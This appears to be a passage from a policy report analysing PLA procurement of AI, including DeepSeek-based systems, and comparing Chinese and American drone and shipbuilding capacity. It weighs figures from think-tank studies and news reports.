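Nontraditional vendors won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The state firms' contracts were more than four times as large on average. The biggest of these firms, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. It has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and supplied products including a translation system and decision-support software.

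The table may understate the role of private companies because it leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, many of which are probably small private firms. But it could also overstate that role, because the researchers accepted what companies said about their own ownership, and some vendors may have concealed state ties.

About half of the research institutions' contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and to seven universities that have long worked for the defence industry. Among ordinary universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test drones.

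Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of their recorded bids and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state firms face real competition. But they included only organisations that won at least twice, which excludes every company that bid and always lost. The notices also name at most three bidders. These success rates therefore would not show whether small private firms lost most often.

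The contracts with a stated value were worth $535.5 million over the two years. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so they made up only about 0.1 per cent of its military spending in that period. The definition of "AI-related" also included data collection and virtual-reality equipment, so not all of this money went on AI.

### What the PLA asks for

CSET's second study covers an earlier stage, when the PLA has published a request but not yet chosen a supplier. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations and intelligence. They did not count the requests by purpose because many were too vague or covered several purposes.

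Many of the requests had small budgets and gave the supplier only three to six months after signing to finish the work. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. They also think the PLA publishes surprisingly specific requests to reach companies that have never worked for it.

One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away. Such a system could pass a target's position from a reconnaissance drone to an aircraft carrying missiles. It would need the reliable communications and integration that Gilli and Gilli consider hard to acquire, so it is a much more ambitious project than an image-recognition model.

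Another PLA customer wanted a library for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings). The supplier would collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and the software would put faces from the library into other videos and generate new scenes with speech. A civilian company could build much of this from products it already sells for film or advertising. The PLA also asked for several models to detect deepfakes.

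Other requests concerned finding submarines. The PLA wanted AI that could recognise a submarine from sonar data, as well as maps of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how sound travels under water. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, so even a modest improvement in detection could matter in a war over Taiwan. Oceanographers and fishing companies use similar data, but they have no recordings of American submarines to train a model on.

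Some of the specifications look unrealistic for such short contracts. One customer wanted recognition cameras with an error rate below one in 10 million. Testers would need about 30 million trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the cameras met this standard. They could attempt this with a huge library of stored images, but not by testing the cameras on people passing through a gate for six months.

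### DeepSeek in the PLA

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, so the PLA could use R1 without buying anything from DeepSeek. The PLA mainly needed an integrator, a company that supplies servers, installs the model and connects it to the customer's data.

The first public signs of military use came within weeks. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour and was "powered by DeepSeek", according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). In March the *South China Morning Post* reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cited the report as evidence that military-civil fusion was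 succeeding.

Private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into PLA systems, according to procurement records analysed in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province. It builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors and AI chips, and advertises that their core components are Chinese. It can also work on classified projects, so it can compete with state firms for jobs that most private companies can't take. DeepSeek provides the model for free, and 100 Trust earns its money from the hardware, with defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars).

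Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents over six months in which PLA customers asked for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters counted only about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The counts may differ because one tender can involve several documents. Both numbers are tiny for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

Later requests also cover other companies' models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is the source for the two 2025 requests in the table below. The others come from the congressional report, as summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

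| Date of request | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | An adaptable model for a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for cyberattacks |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
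| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records |

In January and May 2026, the PLA wanted systems that could run models from more than one company. With such a system, an army can switch to a better model from any of the suppliers without starting again, which could greatly reduce fielding time.

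The first installation takes longer. The PLA requested the cyber range about two months after R1 came out. If choosing a supplier took another month and the work took three to six, the prototype would arrive six to nine months after the model's release, and its users would still need training. By then DeepSeek or a competitor would probably have published a better model. IANS also describes a July 2026 request for a cyber range with two functions, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", that were also named in the March 2025 request. If both requests were for the same project, the PLA was still buying parts of it sixteen months later.

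PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology argue that its efficient design would let it run near the fighting, where jamming can cut links to data centres. They think it could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. According to Cheung and Lau, they prefer the "more compact" V3, although it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a small drone. DeepSeek has also released much smaller models, and in May 2025 a PLA laboratory that was seeking Nvidia chips wanted to run one with 70 billion parameters.

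Some of the PLA's work with language models bypasses contractors. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), more than 80 Chinese papers and patents describe researchers at military and security-linked institutions using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones for defence purposes. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and agents' reports. A state institute can therefore adapt a civilian model for military use itself.

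It is less clear how closely the developers themselves cooperate with the PLA. CTech reported that a US State Department spokesperson had told Reuters that DeepSeek "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. The requests can't confirm this, because an integrator can download DeepSeek's models without telling the company. There is more direct evidence about Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact to Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

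### What the documents leave out

Both CSET studies rely on documents that the PLA chose to publish, so they exclude classified purchases, which probably include much of the PLA's most important work. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons. The two datasets would therefore not include AI inside a new missile or fighter, even if the PLA had spent far more on it than on everything they do include.

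The studies also don't measure how many requests lead to a working product. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give a success rate, because the two sets do not match request by request. The PLA may announce one purchase several times, or award a contract without publishing the result. Even a signed contract doesn't show whether the system worked. In November 2024, for example, the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters could not establish the outcome of the request.

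Other evidence fills only some of these gaps. The PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can't show how well their software works or how many units have them. The congressional investigators also identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

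### Does military-civil fusion work?

Optimism about military-civil fusion rests mainly on the number and variety of suppliers. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors in the 2025 study were founded after 2010, and private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. The number of AI-related awards was also 20 per cent higher in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues concluded that China may have made its inefficient defence sector more competitive, but they could not tell whether the policy was responsible. Chinese technology companies were growing quickly in those years, and many would have looked for military customers without encouragement.

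Because of corruption, the best suppliers may not win PLA contracts. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department asked the public to report procurement offences going back to October 2017, including helping favoured companies win bids. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, was removed as defence minister in October 2023, and the Communist Party later expelled him for bribery. The PLA also publishes the names of suppliers it has barred, some for submitting false documents or colluding on bids. These bans show that the PLA catches some cheating, but not how many AI contracts went to companies that lied about what they could do. Short contracts limit the damage, because the PLA loses only a few months and a modest sum if a prototype fails.

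New companies also face rules that have little to do with the quality of their products. Many requests are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest start-ups, while Western armed forces run programmes to attract them. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, would have been too young to bid in 2025, but the PLA got its models through older integrators. The rule does more harm when a start-up makes drones or sensors, because integrators cannot download them as they can a model.

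State conglomerates still received 63 per cent of the money in the 2025 study, and they dominate the market for major weapons, where China protects them from competition. But spending is a poor guide to where the PLA gets its best AI, because a $170,000 program may be as useful as a radar that costs ten times as much. State firms can also put civilian AI into weapons themselves, as Norinco did with its vehicle. They will have to do most of this work for missiles and warships, and Probasco and colleagues note that these firms have struggled with the technologies that intelligentization requires.

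Even successful private suppliers often have close ties to the state. Tengden's founder came from the state aviation industry, and public money helped the company grow. This may be an advantage for the PLA, since such founders understand both military requirements and the people who set them. But it also makes Tengden's success weak evidence that a company without those connections could do the same.

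On this evidence, the PLA has good access to commercial language models and other software, but much more limited access to complete weapons from the civilian sector. In October 2025, Cheung and Lau still described its adoption of DeepSeek as at an early stage. Many of the later requests are for office work, training and experiments, so they don't establish that combat units use the models regularly.

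### Prussian and German suppliers

The PLA gets open-weight models much as Prussia's army got its railways. The Prussian government encouraged railway building in the 1840s by guaranteeing interest to investors, and merchants and passengers then paid for most of the traffic. In wartime the army could use the same lines and trains with few changes. The PLA can likewise take a model that Alibaba developed for business customers and run it in a headquarters.

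Prussia took much longer to adopt new weapons. Alfred Krupp sent the army a steel cannon for testing in 1847 but received his first large order, for about 300 guns, only in 1859. Until then, his company relied largely on sales of civilian products, especially steel wheels and axles for railways. A Chinese company that wins a three-month contract gets an answer from the military far sooner than Krupp did.

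Germany's route to the tank was more like the PLA's experiments. In the late 1920s the army secretly ordered a few test tanks from Daimler, Krupp and Rheinmetall, disguised them as tractors in its records, and tested them at Kazan. It began buying light tanks in quantity in 1934. By then its officers had learned from the trials and were planning whole divisions around tanks, so the companies knew what the army wanted and could expect large orders. The PLA has many more suppliers than Germany had and gets its prototypes in months rather than years. But the requests described here come from separate units and laboratories, and a prototype that one of them likes will reach the rest of the force only if someone higher up decides to buy it for them.

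## Chinese drone and ship production

If the PLA decides to buy a drone that one of its units has tested, Chinese factories can probably build it in very large numbers. AI makes this production capacity more valuable, because software adds more when more machines run it. Suppose new targeting software raises the share of attack drones that hit a target from 30 to 45 per cent. A force with 1,000 drones would get 150 more hits and a force with a million would get 150,000 more, although the software costs the same to write in both cases.

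Factories also have to replace losses. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits, and many others crash or miss. Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (Tollast, 2025), gives a typical success rate of 30 per cent for FPV flights. In July 2025 Ukraine reportedly spent 60 drones on a single Russian tank with extra armour. At $500 each they would have cost $30,000, far less than the $250,000 price of a missile that can hit a tank out of the launcher's sight.

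Large numbers of weapons may also make AI necessary. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology writer Ferguson (2026) argues that people cannot direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, or react in time to 10,000 drones arriving at once. He expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI, training data and the ability to organise all three, and thinks China is most likely to win. But so far Ukraine and Russia have fought with enormous numbers of drones that people mostly steer one at a time.

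### Drone output and parts

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones, the small aircraft with four or more propellers, according to Tollast. That share includes parts as well as complete drones.

The number of drones China makes is much less certain. Ferguson expects 8 to 15 million in 2026, but his only support for this range is a page of statistics about DJI, the largest Chinese manufacturer. Trade and registration figures suggest a more cautious estimate. Airmobi's *Skyeye 5000 on the 2025 Shenzhen UAV Expo*, from an industry website, puts exports at 3.25 million drones in the first eleven months of 2024, or about 3.5 million a year. These drones cost about $600 each on average, so most must have been small. The number of drones registered in China rose by about 1.1 million, or 51 per cent, to 3.29 million in 2025, according to the People's Government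 of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026).

Adding exports to new registrations gives roughly 4.7 million drones a year. The two figures come from different years, and the sum leaves out replacement and unregistered drones, so the true number is probably higher. Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026) cites China's statistics bureau for a 37.3 per cent rise in civilian drone production in 2025.

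China's control over the materials inside drones is even stronger. The figures below come from CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* and from S&P Global, which cites the International Energy Agency.

| Material | Used in | China's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | Magnets | 91% |
| Permanent magnets | Motors | 90% (CSIS) or 94% (S&P Global) |
| Processed lithium | Batteries | About two-thirds |
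| Graphite for anodes | Batteries | More than 70% |

Reliable figures for China's share of finished motors and cameras are harder to find. But both sides in the Ukraine war depend on Chinese cameras, motors, processors and flight controllers, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reports that Ukraine's industry delivers hundreds of thousands of uncrewed systems a month and still relies on imported Chinese parts.

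In late 2024 China used this position against Skydio, an American drone maker, by cutting off its supply of batteries. Skydio then had to ration them. CEPA's *Reality Check* attributes the cutoff to Skydio's cooperation with Taiwan. Analysts it cites think the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type of battery.

Other countries can make these parts, but at a higher price. One expert told Tollast that magnets from outside China would cost ten times as much. An FPV drone also needs a flight controller and a speed controller for its motors. A pair that met American rules against Chinese parts cost about $180 in 2025, while a Ukrainian supplier sold comparable Chinese sets for $70. War on the Rocks counted 16 American makers of motors and rotors that met the Pentagon's rules. Motors are fairly easy to make, so the United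 States struggles mainly with price and volume.

Drones need little magnet material. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams, so a million four-motor drones need 20 to 60 tonnes. World magnet output is hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, and a modest government stockpile could supply several million drones. The United States could therefore reduce this weakness well before its magnet industry was as large as China's, although a stockpile would help only if domestic manufacturers could turn the magnets into motors.

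### Chinese military drones

China publishes no inventory of its military drones, so outsiders piece one together from orders, exhibitions and sightings. The PLA already flies medium-sized combat drones such as the TB-001. It has also ordered one million small attack drones for delivery by 2026, according to a trade report that Tollast cites. If the order is real and the suppliers filled it, the PLA has several times as many small drones as the American military plans to buy.

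The Jiutian, a cargo drone from the state aircraft maker AVIC, is one of China's larger drones and first flew in December 2025. It has a 25-metre wingspan and can carry six tonnes, according to *Unmanned logistics sector takes wing* (Ren, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*. It could presumably carry weapons or smaller drones as well as freight.

China's civilian drones give the PLA a reserve it could convert to military use. China had an estimated 251,000 agricultural drones in 2024, built to carry heavy loads of fertiliser or pesticide in bad weather. Ukraine based its R18 bomber, which drops anti-tank grenades, closely on farming drones of this kind. An army that took over farm drones would still need bombs, radios that resist jamming and trained pilots, but it would already have the drones themselves, which are the most expensive part.

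Chinese companies also advertise equipment with few obvious civilian uses. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes radar-absorbing coatings and a radio link with a range of 100 kilometres, both found at exhibitions. Xuzhou Shuotai, a small firm, offered an AI camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for drones with 10-inch propellers. In a 2026 state television report, engineers from the defence conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group Corporation said that one person could control a swarm of 96 drones, and that the drones would continue their mission if they lost their signal.

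In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) advised against reading much into such displays. They were writing about a mock-up of the CH-7 stealth drone at China's main air show. Even if its software worked, the drone would be only as useful as the weakest part of the network of satellites, ships, aircraft and staff around it. Their advice applies well to the swarm of 96 but less well to FPV drones, which have been deadly in Ukraine with little more support than a pilot and a second drone to find targets.

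### How much AI the drones use

Drones vary widely in how much AI they use. Most small drones in Ukraine have no AI for choosing or following a target.

| Type | What the person does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Flies the drone by video until it hits | Millions in Ukraine and Russia |
| Locks on to a target | Picks the target, then lets software fly the last stretch | A small percentage of the drones in Ukraine |
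| Coordinated swarm | Gives a group of drones a task | Chinese state firm's demonstration with 96 drones |

Lock-on software helps most when the enemy jams the radio link, because the drone no longer needs its pilot for the final approach. It also shortens pilot training. Tollast reports that the cheap circuit boards that run the software have become easier to get, and that some Russian drones use a Chinese board, the Orange Pi, to fly themselves. Both sides in Ukraine now also beat jamming without AI, by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables.

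A swarm is much harder, since the drones have to divide up targets among themselves and adjust when the enemy shoots some of them down. Ferguson thinks China leads the world in swarm-control software and points to Chinese displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. These displays are weak evidence, because each drone in a light show follows a path planned in advance, with a clear satellite signal, nothing to find and nobody trying to stop it. The company does learn to build, charge and launch 30,000 drones together, which would be useful to an army.

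There is no public proof that PLA units regularly use either lock-on drones or swarms. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it wants for AI-enabled warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. For now, China's advantage in small drones is in hardware. It could add AI later fairly cheaply by fitting a camera module to an existing design.

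### American programmes and deliveries

Since 2023, the American military has set large targets for drones and fallen well short of them. In August of that year, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. In January 2025, before the deadline, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about whether the program would last. The Pentagon kept many details of Replicator secret, so its results are hard to compare with its goal.

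Its main successor for small drones, the Drone Dominance Program, is easier to follow. In each "Gauntlet" round, soldiers test drones from competing companies, and the Pentagon orders from the best. The goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Ferguson gives the original plan as 300,000.

The winners of the first round were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. More than five months later, on 25 August 2026, the programme's website showed that they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, or 60 per cent. Harper puts the first round's orders at about 30,000, which may include later additions. Only three of the eleven companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames a shortage of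 motors, batteries, sensors and chips from outside China. He says American companies can now assemble FPV drones for almost as little as Russia and Ukraine pay, so they could presumably make many more if they had the parts.

The programme has improved the drones. Only 24 per cent of those in the first round flew 10 kilometres. In the second round, in the late summer of 2026, all 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners. That would bring the total for the two rounds to between 82,000 and 90,000 drones, which is less than half of the goal, and two rounds remain.

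Announced delivery totals can combine attack drones with defences against them. In November 2026 the Pentagon said that one of its offices had sent more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, at a cost of about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest were about 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The American military had formed its first squadron of one-way attack drones only in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

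Larger drones will take longer. By 2032, the US Air Force wants to have 500 jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). It also wants to replace the MQ-9 Reaper, a slow, propeller-driven drone, with large numbers of a cheaper successor. Dozens of Reapers were lost in the war with Iran in 2026, and an Air Force general called the rate of loss "concerning" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, 2026).

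In August 2026 President Trump accepted a finding that American industry makes too few drones and drone parts, and might not be able to increase production enough in a war. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) imposes a 100 per cent tariff on drones heavier than 25 kilograms and on some parts, and 25 per cent on most lighter drones. A 25 per cent tariff on further parts starts in February 2027. The tariffs will make American drones more expensive in the short run, because their makers still import many of these parts. Companies that build factories in the United States can avoid the tariffs during construction.

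### How many drones each side could replace

A rough estimate of wartime losses shows how far apart China and the United States are in drone production. Ferguson writes that Ukraine produces and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Most attack drones don't come back, so the number used is a fair estimate of the number lost. At 10,000 a day, a force would lose 300,000 a month.

The table compares that loss rate with several levels of production. It spreads the American goal evenly over two years. No one outside the country knows how much of China's civilian production the PLA could take over, so the shares of 10 and 25 per cent are assumptions.

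| Source of drones | Drones a month | Share of losses replaced |
|---|---|---|
| US: deliveries from the first Gauntlet | 2,500 | 0.8% |
| US: three leading makers in July 2025 | 4,000 | 1.3% |
| US: goal of 200,000 | 8,300 | 2.8% |
| China: 10% of 4.7 million a year | 39,000 | 13% |
| China: reported order of one million, over one year | 83,000 | 28% |
| China: 25% of 15 million a year | 310,000 | 104% |

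Even in the least favourable case for China, it would replace almost five times as many drones as the United States would if the United States met its goal. China would replace all its losses only in the most favourable case. If each side lost 1,000 drones a day instead, China could replace all of them in every case, while the United States could replace at most 28 per cent.

Better American software would close only part of this almost fivefold gap. If 30 per cent of drones hit their targets, perfect software could raise the number of hits by a factor of 3.3 at most. Software could still help in other ways, such as by choosing more valuable targets.

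In a short war, stockpiles matter more than production. A force that loses 300,000 drones a month for three months needs 900,000. In that time the United States, at its target rate, would make about 25,000 and need a stockpile of 875,000. China, in its least favourable case, would make 117,000 and need 783,000. These requirements are similar, but China could meet more of its requirement from the 3.29 million drones its citizens have registered.

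The example probably exaggerates the number of drones a war between China and the United States would use. Ukraine's loss rate comes from a land war with a front hundreds of miles long, and a fight at sea would need fewer, bigger drones. But Ukraine reached that rate with Chinese parts, which the United States could not buy during a war with China.

### The 232-fold shipbuilding gap

China's advantage in ships looks larger still. The best-known figure comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that appeared online in July 2023. It puts Chinese shipyard capacity at about 23.25 million tons and American capacity at less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of at least 232 to 1.

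The slide gives shipbuilding capacity in gross tonnage, which measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. The figures cover whole industries, not just naval yards. Gross tonnage favours countries that build big, simple ships. One of the largest container ships measures more than 230,000 gross tons, over twice the slide's figure for annual US capacity, but most of that volume is cargo space.

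The US Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine, but a spokesperson told Trevithick (2023), in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, that analysts had compiled it from public sources and had not meant it as a "deep-dive" into China's commercial industry. Trevithick could not tell how far the American figure included commercial yards, or how the analysts had estimated that naval work brings in over 70 per cent of Chinese shipbuilding revenue. That share is surprisingly high for the world's largest builder of merchant ships.

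The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity* gives China 46.59 per cent of the world shipbuilding market and the United States 0.13 per cent, a ratio of about 360 to one. CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* reports that China's largest state-owned shipbuilder built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than all American yards have built since the Second World War. The gap in merchant shipbuilding is therefore real, whether it is 230-fold or 360-fold, but it is far smaller for warships.

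### The two fleets

The US Navy counts "battle force" ships, meaning combat ships, submarines and the larger vessels that support them. The table's 2020 counts and 2035 projections come from the same intelligence slide. The shares of newer ships come from CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, and the tonnages are common estimates of the weight of water the ships displace.

| | China | United States |
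|---|---|---|
| Battle force ships, 2020 | 355 | 296 |
| Battle force ships, 2035 (projected) | 475 | 305–317 |
| Warships launched after 2010 | about 70% | about 25% |
| Total displacement | 2–3 million tons | about 4 million tons |

China's navy has more ships than the US Navy, but the American ships are heavier and include eleven large aircraft carriers. By 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 370 Chinese ships. These totals can change for administrative reasons. The Chinese count fell to 340 in 2021 because the navy had transferred 22 small warships to the coast guard. The coast guard has more than 150 patrol ships of over 1,000 tons and could take part in a war.

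The projections imply that China will add about eight ships a year to its fleet after retirements, and the United States about one. Launches can be estimated by applying each country's share of ships launched since 2010 to fleets of 370 and 296. This gives about 260 Chinese ships and 74 American ones, or 3.5 to one. The estimate is rough because CSIS may define warships differently. By tonnage, the ratio was closer to two to one from 2015 to 2017, when China launched almost 400,000 tons of naval ships, about 130,000 a year, and the United States launched about half as much.

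Newer ships are not necessarily better, but the Office of Naval Intelligence judged in 2020 that Chinese ships were increasingly comparable in quality to American ones. A ratio of two or three to one, kept up for decades, would be enough to change the balance at sea, since Britain held off Germany before 1914 with a smaller one.

The US and Chinese navies are both at an early stage with uncrewed vessels. Apart from the hundred or so boats and underwater vehicles sent to the Middle East, the US Navy has moved slowly. Jamison (2026), in *GAO Urges Navy to Accelerate Robotic, Autonomous Systems Development*, reports that the Navy has still not fully carried out reforms it identified in 2021. China has paraded underwater drones but revealed little about how many it has. Chinese shipyards could build simple uncrewed boats in large numbers, since these need no crew quarters and can use commercial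 engines.

### Merchant yards and warships

A yard that builds container ships cannot simply switch to destroyers. A destroyer needs radars, missile launchers, protected wiring and quiet machinery, and the workers who fit and test them take years to train. A navy may run short of missiles and radars before it runs short of hulls. Corruption can also harm production by causing defective weapons and poor quality control, according to *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of Chinese military weaknesses.

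China has less switching to do between civilian and military production than most countries because it builds most of its warships at yards that also build merchant ships. Foreign companies, many of them from countries allied with the United States, buy 75 per cent of the ships from these yards. Their purchases keep the workers and docks busy between naval orders, and some of their technology reaches the naval side.

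Spare capacity would help most with repairs. A destroyer takes years to build, so one begun after war broke out would probably miss the fighting, while a damaged ship might return within months. According to the intelligence slide, more than 50 Chinese dry docks could hold an aircraft carrier. American yards already struggle in peacetime. In November 2022, 18 of the US Navy's 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, against a target of no more than ten. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2021 that the Navy had not had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War.

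### Range in the Pacific

Small drones are much less useful in the Pacific than in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the American base on Guam is about 3,000 kilometres from mainland China. A drone with a range of 15 kilometres could not cross the strait. Most of the millions of drones China makes each year could therefore not take part in the opening battle at sea.

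FPV drones could matter once Chinese troops had landed on Taiwan. The troops would want them for the same reasons Ukrainian and Russian troops do, and ships could carry them across. Attackers can also launch small drones close to their targets, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it struck Russian bombers at their bases with drones controlled through commercial mobile phone networks. A similar attack on Guam would require smuggling in the drones first.

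Longer-range drones cost more and are made in different factories. Ukraine has hit targets up to 1,000 miles away with fixed-wing drones. The Jiutian has a ferry range of 7,000 kilometres, which normally means the distance an aircraft can fly one way with little or no load. It would not get nearly as far carrying six tonnes, and an aircraft of that size would be at least as easy to shoot down as the Reapers were in the war with Iran. China's experience with batteries, motors and cheap electronics would still help it make long-range drones, and its car industry could help with engines.

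The short distance to Taiwan also helps the defenders. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has proposed filling the strait with uncrewed systems to create a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet. Slow transports crowded with troops are better targets for cheap drones than dispersed soldiers. The drones would have to be on Taiwan or nearby when the war begins, because China could block later deliveries. Taiwan expected to make only about 10,000 military drones in 2025.

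### Submarines

Submarines could do serious damage to China's large surface fleet. Jones and colleagues describe submarine warfare and the hunt for enemy submarines as an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, which has been slow to develop modern equipment and methods for finding them. Their study is based partly on interviews with military personnel from six countries and territories, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan, who have dealt with the PLA. These interviewees mostly see the PLA in peacetime and from the outside.

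If American submarines can operate near Taiwan without being found, building more surface ships gives them more targets. This seriously limits China's advantage, because an invasion would depend on transports crossing the strait. The PLA could partly counter the submarines by laying many seabed sensors in waters close to home and analysing the sounds with the kind of AI it has already asked suppliers for. Jones and colleagues also report that the navy is working to improve.

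Production matters under water too. In late 2022, 18 of the US Navy's 50 attack submarines were out of action, leaving 32 for the whole world. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies build many relatively cheap underwater drones to gather intelligence, lay mines and attack ships. American experience in undersea warfare would help in designing them. But the drones would also need batteries and electric motors, so the United States would face the same shortages as in the Drone Dominance Program if it tried to build them in quantity.

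China's other naval weakness is supplying forces over long distances. Jones and colleagues think it would struggle to do so beyond the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, because it has few overseas bases and limited air and sea transport. They consider the PLA a particularly serious threat within that line, where it can deploy forces in large numbers. A war over Taiwan would take place mostly in this area, where China's production matters most.

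### Allied shipyards and drone factories

Comparing China only with the United States gives a 360-fold gap but leaves out South Korea and Japan, two of the world's three largest shipbuilding countries. South Korea has 29.24 per cent of the market and Japan 17.25 per cent, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Together with the United States, they have 46.62 per cent, slightly more than China's 46.59 per cent.

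American governments have found it difficult to use this capacity. American law has long required the Navy to have its warships built at home unless the president grants a waiver, and shipbuilders and their representatives in Congress defend the rule. Repairs are easier to send abroad, and the Navy was considering Japanese yards for them in 2023. Yards in South Korea and Japan are within range of Chinese missiles, so in a war their governments would have to decide whether working on American warships was worth the risk of attack.

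Allies can add less in drones than in ships. NATO members together ordered only tens of thousands of multirotor drones through 2025, and Tollast expects Ukraine to have no surplus to sell soon. Ukraine has more experience of mass drone warfare than any American ally, and its designs could help American and European companies. Most allied factories would still need a source of magnets and batteries outside China. Ferguson suggests placing drone factories in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These would be close to the likely fighting and, like the shipyards, within reach of Chinese missiles.

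## Reorganising the Chinese military around AI

Prussia and Germany both changed how they organised and trained their armies before they won victories with railways and tanks. The PLA has also changed a great deal since 2015. But Chinese leaders designed most of its reforms to make the army, navy, air force and rocket force fight together, and few of the changes so far depend on AI.

### The reforms of 2015–16 and 2024

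*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) traces the first reforms to problems at the top of the PLA. Its four General Departments had become separate power bases and undermined the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. The army dominated these departments and ran the country's seven military regions, so the navy and air force had little influence. The PLA also had no permanent headquarters for directing a war, and would have had to set one up after the fighting started.

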